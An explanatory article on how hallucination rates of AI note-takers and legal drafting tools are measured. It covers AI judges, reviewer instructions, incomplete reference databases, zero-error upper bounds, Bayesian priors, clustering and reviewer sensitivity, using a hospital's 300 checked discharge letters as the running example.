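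Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 suspected errors, using the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The original instruction told the reviewer to refute an error "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The new one asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. Fox and colleagues call the original instruction strict and the new one lenient, referring to how each treats a claim that something is wrong. In the table, they appear as "refute" and "sign-off".

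| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, the same model upheld 1,023 suspected errors instead of 121. The 1,023 included all 134 that the full panel had upheld. A vendor could truthfully report at least one error in 28% of these notes, and a critic in 97%. The choice of model had a smaller effect. Under the refute instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone.

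The new instruction changed both how sure the reviewer had to be and how serious the error had to be, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each change mattered. Much of the increase probably came from minor problems. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, whereas the sign-off review upheld 88.5%. The 96.5% is therefore closer to the share of notes that a careful reader would want to edit than to the share that could harm someone. The size of the increase also depends on the over-inclusive search, which gave the reviewer many doubtful cases to decide.

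Clinicians checked small samples of the panel's verdicts without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician who was also an author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests most of the 618 upheld errors are real. But the samples also included 13 of the 1,697 errors that the panel had rated highly important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. If even half of the 1,697 are genuine, the true total is more than double the 618.

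This evidence is weak. The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, but they may have been inclined to accept whatever a system had flagged, and the samples included no deliberately wrong items to test for this. In a separate check of ten omissions that the panel had rejected, the physician considered eight of the rejections fair and could not decide about the other two, but saw only an extract of most of the notes. The 31.3% is probably too low by an ordinary clinician's standard, but nobody has measured by how much.

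### How accurate AI judges are

AI judges do well when they check one statement at a time against a record. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues built to check clinical texts. It splits a text into short statements, retrieves related facts from the patient's electronic record, and asks a language model whether those facts support each statement. Fox and colleagues report that the system's best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays.

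The judge's 93.2% agreement with clinicians is not corrected for chance. If clinicians considered 90% of the statements supported, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time. Even at 93.2% agreement, the judge would disagree with the clinicians on an average of roughly two statements in a 30-statement letter.

Liu and colleagues tested how well models find citation errors in legal drafts. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, so that the originals were unlikely to contain AI-generated text, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. Each model could search a case law database and the web, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt.

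GPT-5, a model from August 2025, found 84.4% of the errors, a share called recall or reviewer sensitivity. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a known error, a share called precision. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 55.0%. F1 is useful for ranking systems, but it cannot show on its own whether a system misses errors or raises false alarms. Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had a higher F1 of 68.8% but found fewer of the errors.

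| For every 100 real errors | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 84 | 63 |
| Missed | 16 | 37 |
| False flags | 122 | 20 |
| Total flags | 207 | 83 |

If an evaluator counted every flag as an error, GPT-5's total would be about twice the true number, and Claude Code's would be about a sixth too low. Claude Code's total is closer only because its missed errors and false flags partly cancel out, and they would cancel differently in documents with fewer errors. If errors were ten times rarer and false flags stayed as common, only about one in 16 of GPT-5's flags would be right. An evaluator therefore needs someone to confirm the flags before counting them, and an estimate of how many errors the judge missed.

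GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented rulings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the page numbers of the official reports, so no model could check those reliably. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those models make themselves. For example, Liu and colleagues made the false quotations by changing a word or two, whereas a model may invent a whole sentence.

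### Why missing content is harder to find

A judge can check a drug dose in a letter by searching the file for that drug. An omission leaves nothing in the letter to search for, so the judge has to work through the file, decide which facts belong in the letter, and check that each one is there.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight designs of AI judge on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for a single error in one of them, either a missing fact or something added or altered. Each design's score was the percentage of pairs in which it rated the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. The designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

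In practice a judge sees one note and has no perfect copy to compare it with. The design that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. The judges ran without extended reasoning to keep costs down. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better, but still flagged only about 20% of the notes with omissions, along with under 4% of the sound ones.

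Checking each fact separately, as described earlier, raised detection to 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that followed the same procedure detected 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Both methods usually missed an omission if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Both were also run at the same settings on real notes from the three commercial products. Among the notes in which Fox and colleagues' audit had found nothing wrong, the separate checks flagged 22% and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of those flags may be real omissions that the audit missed. A hospital would have to recalibrate either method on its own letters before relying on it.

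Human reviewers may not share this weakness with omissions. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed most errors, but they caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. In three published audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In Fox and colleagues' study, which used an AI panel, the share was 23.1%. The panel upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. When reviewers are told to reject a suspected error if the draft can be defended, omissions are easy to dismiss, because someone can nearly always argue that the note didn't need the missing fact.

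Some judges ignore omissions by design. Composo instructs the judge it runs in production that "Omissions are NOT errors", according to the prompt printed in the same paper. That is a reasonable choice for a tool meant to catch false statements, but a buyer who saw only its pass rate could think the notes were complete.

### When the reference database is incomplete

The result of a database check can depend almost entirely on the database, even though a legal provision either exists or does not. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows this. Ovcharov, who works at the Kyiv company LEX AI, had four commercial models answer 100 questions about Ukrainian law. Software looked up each article of law they cited in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions and counted any article missing from it as a hallucination.

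The first version of the database held about 467,000 citation records, and checks against it counted 15% to 21% of the four models' citations as hallucinated. Ten weeks later the database held 331 million records, and the rates for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. The ranking of the models also changed, but with only 100 questions, the differences between them were too small to support either ranking.

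The small database had roughly one record for every 700 in the large one. If the smaller set were a random sample, an article that courts had cited k times would appear in it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/700)^k

An article cited 1,000 times has about a 76% chance of appearing in the small database, and one cited 100 times has a 13% chance. A model that cited less common provisions would therefore seem to hallucinate more, even if every citation was correct. Ovcharov tested this explanation by drawing random samples from the large database. Samples the size of the small database reproduced the models' original scores to within about two percentage points on average.

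An earlier version of Ovcharov's paper presented the high rates as hallucination, which he has since corrected. He analysed a fifth system separately and checked all 54 of its citations that the small database had flagged against an independent register of legislation. All were real articles. The large database flagged only four citations from the main comparison and the fifth system combined. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. He could not tell whether the fourth was invented, repealed or missing from the register.

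Even the low rates leave out real articles that do not support the answer.

AI judges can make the same mistake when they search an incomplete database. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free American case law database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%.

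Clinical references have gaps too. Some studies score a model's note against a clinician's, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found material discrepancies in every note, with an average of 7 to 11 per note. AI models did that audit, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The hospital group's reviewers need to see everything the model had access to. If the model read the pharmacy system and the reviewers have only the ward notes, they will flag correct medication changes as inventions.

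### What to publish with the rate

Fox and colleagues report that NHS England requires hospitals that adopt AI note-takers to obtain the supplier's error rate but sets no standard for producing it. They also cite a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant items, but it counted an item as missed only if the missing information was major or critical.

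A reader can interpret a hallucination rate only if the report also explains how the checkers arrived at it. For the 300 discharge letters, the report would need to state the following.

| What to state | For the 300 letters |
|---|---|
| Who checked | The reviewers' specialties and any link to the vendor, or the exact model and version |
| The instruction | The full text, including what to do when in doubt |
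| What they checked against | Which parts of the patient's file they could see, and whether the model saw the same parts |
| How they settled disagreements | How many letters had two reviewers, how often the two differed, and who decided |
| How accurate the checkers are | The share of known errors they find and the share of sound letters they wrongly flag, with the source of both figures |
| What they looked for | Whether they checked for omissions, and against which list |

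If the group uses an AI judge, it should also keep every flag that a person or a second model later rejected. Fox and colleagues could compare several review standards with little extra work because they had stored each model's verdict. The hospital group could similarly have clinicians review 50 of its letters again, with instructions to be more suspicious. If the number of major errors stays at zero, the result does not depend much on the wording of the instructions, at least for those letters. If it rises to two or three, the first review left out errors that some clinicians consider dangerous.

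The instruction for doubtful cases matters most when reviewers report no errors. Suppose a letter says that a patient should restart a blood thinner after two weeks, and the patient's file contains only an ambiguous entry about restarting it. A reviewer told to record only certain errors will pass the letter, while one told to flag anything that could cause harm will record a major error. Finding no major errors in 300 letters is therefore weaker evidence of safety if reviewers had to be certain than if they had to flag any possible harm.

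## What a few hundred checked documents can rule out

The hospital group's clinicians found no major errors in 300 discharge letters. This puts a limit on how often the model can plausibly make such errors, though it doesn't prove that the model never makes them. A short calculation gives the limit for a sample of any size.

### From a clean sample to an upper bound

Suppose the model makes a major error in a share p of its letters. The formula used earlier for the sentences of a note works for whole letters too. If the letters are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, n letters are all clean with probability

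(1 − p)^n

At a true rate of 2%, 300 letters would all be clean only 0.2% of the time, so the group can dismiss a rate that high. At 0.5%, they would all be clean 22% of the time, which is ordinary luck. The usual convention is to draw the line where a clean sample would happen one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 letters, the bound is 0.99%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which you can work out without a calculator. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded fellow surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming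 no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

| Letters checked, all clean | Upper bound | Rule of three | Letters a year at the bound, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 5,646 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1,476 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 497 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 50 |

The group's clean sample is therefore compatible with up to about 500 letters a year that contain a major error. The real limit is higher if the reviewers missed some errors or if the letters are not independent.

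If a sample contains no hallucinations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's true rate is 0.99%. A model with a higher rate would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty. A group that wanted stronger assurance could use 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 1.5%, or about 760 letters a year.

Statistical software may give a different figure for the same data. Most programs report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. When the sample has no errors, the lower end is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 300 clean letters, its upper end is 1.22% instead of 0.99%. Either figure is correct if the analyst states which kind of interval it comes from.

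### How often a risky model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known error rate would produce a clean sample of 300.

| True rate of major errors | Letters a year, out of 50,000 | Chance that 300 letters are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 74% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 55% |
| 1 in 200 | 250 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

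A check of 300 letters is good at catching a model that makes a major error in one letter in 50. It rarely distinguishes a model that harms five patients a year from one that harms 50, because both will usually pass. Developers who test language models for dangerous behaviour have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

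The group has to check proportionally more letters to rule out a lower rate. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many letters.

| Rate to rule out | Letters needed if all are clean | Letters needed if one has a major error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 for each note they reviewed. At that rate, having two doctors review each letter would cost about £30,000 for 2,995 letters and about £300,000 for 29,956. Discharge letters would probably cost more to review, because searching a patient's file takes longer than searching the transcript of one consultation.

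A group that plans such a check should also ask how likely a good model is to pass it. Suppose the group will accept a rate of one major error per 1,000 letters and requires 2,995 letters without one. A model with half the permitted rate would fail 78% of the time, and a model with a tenth of it would fail about one time in four. If the budget allows, it is better to decide in advance on a larger sample in which one error is acceptable, so that the group doesn't reject a safe product over a single error.

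### When one or two errors turn up

If the clinicians had found one major error in the 300 letters, the observed rate would be 0.33%. To get the upper bound, the group would look for the rate at which a sample this good or better, with one error or none, would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. For 300 letters the solution is 1.57%. With two errors, the equation has a third term and the solution is 2.08%. Statisticians call these limits exact because they come directly from the probabilities of each count. They are also called Clopper-Pearson limits, after the two people who published the method in 1934. The upper limit is roughly 3/n for no errors, 4.7/n for one and 6.3/n for two. Cook uses a different method in *First time seeing a rare event* and gets almost the same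 upper limit for one error, 4.7/n.

Many analysts would use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve, which works well when a sample contains plenty of errors and plenty of clean letters. With very few errors it breaks down:

| Major errors in 300 letters | Exact one-sided upper bound | Exact two-sided interval | Bell-curve interval |
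|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0% to 1.22% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.01% to 1.84% | −0.32% to 0.99% |
| 2 | 2.08% | 0.08% to 2.39% | −0.25% to 1.59% |

If 300 letters contain no errors, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model's error rate is exactly zero. With one, two or three errors, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise the formula for both faults in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also simulated tests of models whose true success rates ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions per test, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

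That shortfall is an average over all possible rates, and it is much larger at the very low error rates that matter to a hospital. If the true rate of major errors is one in 1,000, 74% of samples of 300 letters contain none. For those samples, the bell-curve interval runs from zero to zero and excludes the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues consider the formula adequate for tests with thousands of questions, but it needs a reasonable number of errors in the sample, and when errors are rare even thousands of letters may not contain enough. At a rate of one in 10,000, 74% of samples of 3,000 letters would also contain no errors.

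Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the bell curve with either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation. They prefer these to exact intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety decision, though, the extra width is worth having. The one-sided Wilson bound for 300 clean letters is 0.89%, but a model with a true rate of 0.9%, just above that bound, would produce a clean sample 6.6% of the time, more often than the intended 5%.

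A vendor may respond to a major error by correcting the prompt and asking the hospital to treat the sample as clean. The hospital should refuse and restart the count from zero, because the 299 good letters came from the old version. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that a software repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without failures.

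### What 25 notes can show

Asgari and colleagues' two best experiments, numbers 8 and 11, produced 25 notes each. The exact bounds below assume that every error was in a different note.

| Experiment and kind of error | Errors found | Share of notes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, major hallucinations | 1 | 4% | 17.6% |
| 8, major omissions | 10 | 40% | 58% |
| 11, major hallucinations | 2 | 8% | 23.1% |
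| 11, major omissions | 0 | 0% | 11.3% |

Experiment 11 has the better overall result, but it is still compatible with a major hallucination in almost one note in four. It had no major omissions, yet the true rate could be as high as one note in nine. An error that never appeared in 25 notes could therefore belong in the researchers' lowest likelihood band (under 1%) or their medium band (which starts at 10%).

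The small samples also make it hard to tell which prompts were better. The researchers report that changing the prompt between experiments 3 and 8 cut major hallucinations by 75%, from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good and each of the five errors was equally likely to come from either, a split at least that uneven would still happen three times in eight. But the drop from 61 major omissions in experiment 6 to none in experiment 11 is too big to be luck.

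The paper concludes that careful engineering can achieve "sub-human clinical error rates". Its human figures come from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. Experiment 11 had three hallucinations and 54 omissions, or 0.12 and 2.2 per note. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, since even the upper bound on hallucinations, about 0.3 per note if they occur independently, is well below one. The claim therefore holds up for the average number of errors of any severity, as long as the two sets of reviewers were counting the same things.

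The comparison with clinicians has no support for major errors, because Moramarco and colleagues did not assess how much harm the errors could do, so their study gives no human rate for major ones. If clinicians put a major hallucination in 5% of their notes, the results of experiments 8 and 11 would be compatible with a model that does so more than three times as often.

Selecting the best experiment makes the comparison even more flattering. If 18 equally good prompts each produced a major hallucination in 10% of notes, and their results were independent, the best of the 18 would almost certainly show at most one affected note out of 25. Anyone who picks the prompt with the best result needs to test it again on new consultations before quoting its rate. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of transcripts was small, and say they chose its size so they could compare many set-ups.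 That was a sensible way to look for a better prompt, but it leaves the chosen prompt's error rate largely unknown.

### An upper bound is not an estimate

The hospital group's bound of 0.99% is the highest rate the data allow, and lower rates fit a clean sample better, so the group should not plan for 500 harmful letters a year on the basis of the bound alone. A clean sample would have a 50% chance of occurring if the true rate were 0.23%, or about 115 letters a year, and would be almost certain if the rate were 0.01%.

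A bound also depends on how many documents someone checked, so it is a poor way to compare products. If one vendor checks 300 letters and another checks 3,000, and neither finds a hallucination, their bounds are 1% and 0.1%. That difference comes only from the number of letters checked, so it doesn't suggest that the second model is better.

Adding bounds together can also mislead. Suppose the group's reviewers checked 300 letters for ten kinds of major error, from wrong doses to missing allergies, and found none. Each kind has an upper bound of 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But the upper bound on the share of letters with any of these errors is still 1%, because all 300 letters were free of them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that estimates become too pessimistic in this way when analysts combine figures from the rule of three.

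Using the upper bound as the rate can even make a calculation less cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives. With the rule of three's bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was below 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, it was 5.3%. Assuming the higher rate, which seems cautious about the test, made a serious illness look less likely.

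### Using what was known beforehand

Winkler and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the rule of three ignores everything people knew before they drew the sample. Few buyers would seriously consider a model that might make major errors in half its letters, and the group may have evidence from earlier versions or other hospitals. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst expresses such knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible error rates, called a prior, and then updates it with the sample.

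The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It represents roughly as much knowledge as having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* cases. Updating it means adding the number of errors in the new sample to *a* and the number of clean cases to *b*.

Their main example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, concerns a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. But suppose a radiologist expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was under 0.75%. The prior that matches those beliefs is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients without a reaction, it becomes Beta(0.042, 194.96). The average risk is now 0.022%,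 and the radiologist can be 95% sure the true risk is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule of three's bound.

Analysts can choose a prior meant to express ignorance, but there are several, and they give different bounds for clean samples. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For 300 clean letters it gives a bound of 0.99%, the same as the standard calculation. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), also common, gives 0.64%. Reducing both parameters further brings the bound as close to zero as the analyst likes. Because the bound depends on which supposedly neutral prior is used, Winkler and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that reflects the available evidence and reporting the whole resulting distribution instead of a single worst case.

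### When the prior does most of the work

The dye example also shows the weakness of this approach. Before any of the 167 patients had received the new dye, the radiologist's prior gave an 88% probability that its risk was below 0.11%. The data from those patients raised that probability to 95%. Someone who doubted the prior would have little reason to accept the 95% figure.

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants debated this decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini favoured Bayesian methods, but they showed how little a run without failures can establish. In their simplest model, an observer with no earlier evidence who sees a system run for some time without failing can give it a 50% chance of running that long again before its first failure. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean letters the hospital group has a 50% chance that the next 300 will be clean, and about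 a 0.6% chance that all 50,000 letters in the following year will be.

A strong prior can produce a much more reassuring answer from the same test. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In the cases they worked through, the observer already had to put that chance at 46% to 50% before the test, so the result barely changed the estimate.

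They accepted that strong beliefs could be justified if they had a scientific basis, and looked for one. A supplier's record provides limited evidence. If its last ten products all met the required standard and nothing else is known, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing to meet it, even if it resembles the old ones in every relevant way. For software, they found no accepted measure of how similar two products are. A hospital likewise has trouble judging how far the results for last year's model apply to this year's.

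Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing would be needed without such beliefs. They worked at NASA, where a typical requirement for critical flight software was a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

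Discharge letters are a much easier problem. Ruling out a major error rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean letters, which a large hospital group could manage. The slow part is checking them. Butler and Finelli noted that a slow system can be tested faster than it runs in real life, but that establishing whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Clinicians would need months to review the thousands of letters a model can write overnight.

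Using an AI judge would remove much of that delay, but the result would then depend on the judge. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saw a similar shift when they returned to the subject after 20 years. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubt had become whether the system that marked the answers was trustworthy, rather than whether engineers had run enough tests. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no software could ever be shown to be better than some fixed failure rate. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence about it.

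For the hospital group, a reasonable prior would come from counted letters, not from general confidence in the vendor. Suppose another hospital has checked 1,000 letters from the same model and found one major error. If the group gives those letters full weight, its prior is Beta(1, 999) and its bound is 0.30% before it has checked anything. Its own 300 clean letters lower the bound to 0.23%, or about 115 letters a year, compared with 497 from its own letters alone. Most of that improvement comes from the other hospital's letters. If that hospital had simpler cases or less strict reviewers, the group would be relying on evidence that doesn't apply to its own wards. The group can publish both bounds, 0.99% from its own letters and 0.23% with the other hospital's, along with its reasons for thinking the two hospitals are alike, so that readers can judge whether the evidence applies.

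## Why the true limit is higher than the formula says

The 0.99% upper bound for 300 clean letters assumes that the letters are independent, the reviewers find every major error, the sample resembles the letters to come, and the model stays the same. Real checks rarely meet these assumptions, and when one fails, the true limit is usually higher.

If the hospital group can estimate how related the letters are and how many errors its reviewers miss, it can correct for both by calculation. It can also reweight a sample that has the wrong mix of cases. It will need new letters if the sample left out a kind of case, if someone tuned the prompt on the same letters, or if the vendor has since changed the model.

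### Letters about the same patients

Suppose the 300 letters came from 60 patients with five admissions each. Letters about the same patient draw on much of the same file, so something in the file that causes a hallucination in one letter may cause one in another. Five letters without hallucinations are therefore weaker evidence if they are all about one patient than if they are about five different patients.

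Statisticians describe the relationship with a correlation, r. It is 0 if an error in one letter makes an error in the patient's other letters no more likely, and 1 if a patient's letters are either all faulty or all sound. With m letters per patient, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of letters by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent letters that would carry as much information as the sample. With five letters per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the 300 letters count as about 214 and the upper bound rises from 0.99% to 1.39%. With a correlation of 1, they would count as 60 and the bound would be 4.9%. These bounds are approximate when a sample contains no errors. For the same correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered errors, gives a bound of 1.2%, so the simple formula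 slightly overestimates the bound here.

A sample without major errors can't show how strongly major errors cluster, but the group could estimate the correlation from its minor errors or borrow a figure from another study. Fox and colleagues published enough to calculate one. Their 95% interval for the share of affected notes, which allowed for clustering within consultations, was 27.0% to 35.6%. Treating the notes as independent gave 27.6% to 35.3%. The difference in width implies a design effect of about 1.25 and, with about four notes per consultation, a correlation of about 0.08.

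The same study shows that a small correlation matters more in large groups. The panel reviewed 5,898 suspected errors, about 42 per consultation. The correlation was again about 0.08, but the design effect was about 4, so the suspected errors carried about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

Some tests produce many notes from very few consultations. In a 2026 study led by the US Veterans Health Administration and summarised in NEJM Clinician, 11 AI note-takers wrote up the same five simulated visits. That makes 55 notes, but the study tested only the problems that came up in those five visits.

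Asgari and colleagues deliberately reused transcripts to test each new prompt on the same consultations as the prompt it was meant to improve on. This makes comparisons between prompts fairer, but it adds notes without adding consultations. If the first 17 experiments all used the same 25 transcripts, their 425 notes would count as about 163 independent notes at a correlation of 0.1 between notes from the same transcript, and as about 47 at a correlation of 0.5.

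Each additional letter about the same patient adds less information. At a correlation of 0.1, letters about 60 patients can never count as more than 600 independent letters, however many are checked per patient. The simplest remedy is to draw one letter per patient and spread the sample across wards and authors. If the clinicians have already checked the letters, the group can publish the bound for several plausible correlations.

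### Errors the reviewers missed

Suppose a share p of letters contain major errors, and reviewers detect major errors in a share s of those letters, where s is the reviewer sensitivity. They will then record major errors in a share p × s of all letters. A clean sample gives an upper bound on p × s, so dividing that bound by s gives the upper bound on p.

At 70% sensitivity, 0.99% becomes 1.42%. With the clustering above, it becomes 1.98%, or about 990 letters a year instead of 497.

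| Share of major errors found | Bound for 300 independent letters | Bound for 300 letters about 60 patients | Letters a year at the higher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 1.39% | 694 |
| 90% | 1.10% | 1.54% | 771 |
| 70% | 1.42% | 1.98% | 992 |
| 50% | 1.99% | 2.78% | 1,388 |
| 30% | 3.31% | 4.63% | 2,314 |

Even 70% may be too high, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. But sensitivity can be higher for serious errors. The single-prompt judge described earlier flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, while Fox and colleagues report that it caught 58.9% of the critical omissions. The group needs the sensitivity for major errors specifically.

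An organization can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in some letters and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from published sources and asked a language model to check the data. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. The researchers also swapped two columns and some rows, which put wrong data in 40 cells. The model accepted all 40 and cited page numbers for them.

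A small test leaves the sensitivity uncertain. If the clinicians find 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the true figure could be as low as 49% at 95% confidence. Using 49% raises the bound for the clustered letters to 2.8%. This figure is cautious because it uses the worst plausible value for both the error rate in the letters and the reviewers' sensitivity.

When a sample contains errors, simulation can combine the uncertainty from sampling with the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy less conservatively. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different peer reviewers made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs. The study then repeated its calculation 10,000 times, each with a new random draw of papers and a new random value for the judge's accuracy, and took the middle 95% of the results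 as its interval. This method does not help when the sample has no errors, because every random draw from it will also have none.

Dividing by sensitivity assumes that every recorded error is real, which is reasonable if a senior clinician confirms each one. For a checker whose false alarms nobody removes, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the false alarm rate is f, the checker flags a share p × s + (1 − p) × f of the letters. Solving for the true rate gives

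p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The result is unstable when s and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The single-prompt judge has a sensitivity of 36.9% and a false alarm rate of 6.2%. If it flagged 8% of the hospital's letters, the estimated true rate of omissions would be 5.9%. At 7% flagged, the estimate would be 2.6%, and at 6% it would be negative.

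A checker that almost never reports errors can't set a useful limit on the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, so the formula would put the failure rate at no more than about 3%. Human reviewers found 23 defects in the same conversations.

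The gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. It was not connected to the AI judge that scored the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, yet the gate passed every one. Planting one obvious error would have exposed the problem.

Sensitivity measured on test cases can also differ from sensitivity on the documents being checked. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on online content moderation, warns that the correction will be wrong if risky items are harder to label than those in a convenient test set. The hospital should therefore plant some of its errors in long, complicated files.

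Checking more documents with the same AI judge does not remove its bias. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to judge chatbots' answers to simulated patients. Two of the judges, given the same answers, produced opposite and statistically significant results on which writing style more often led a chatbot to recommend medical care.

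### Estimating misses from two reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same letters separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. A found 8 of B's 10, which suggests A finds about 80% of all errors. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15. Together they found 14 different errors, so they both missed about one.

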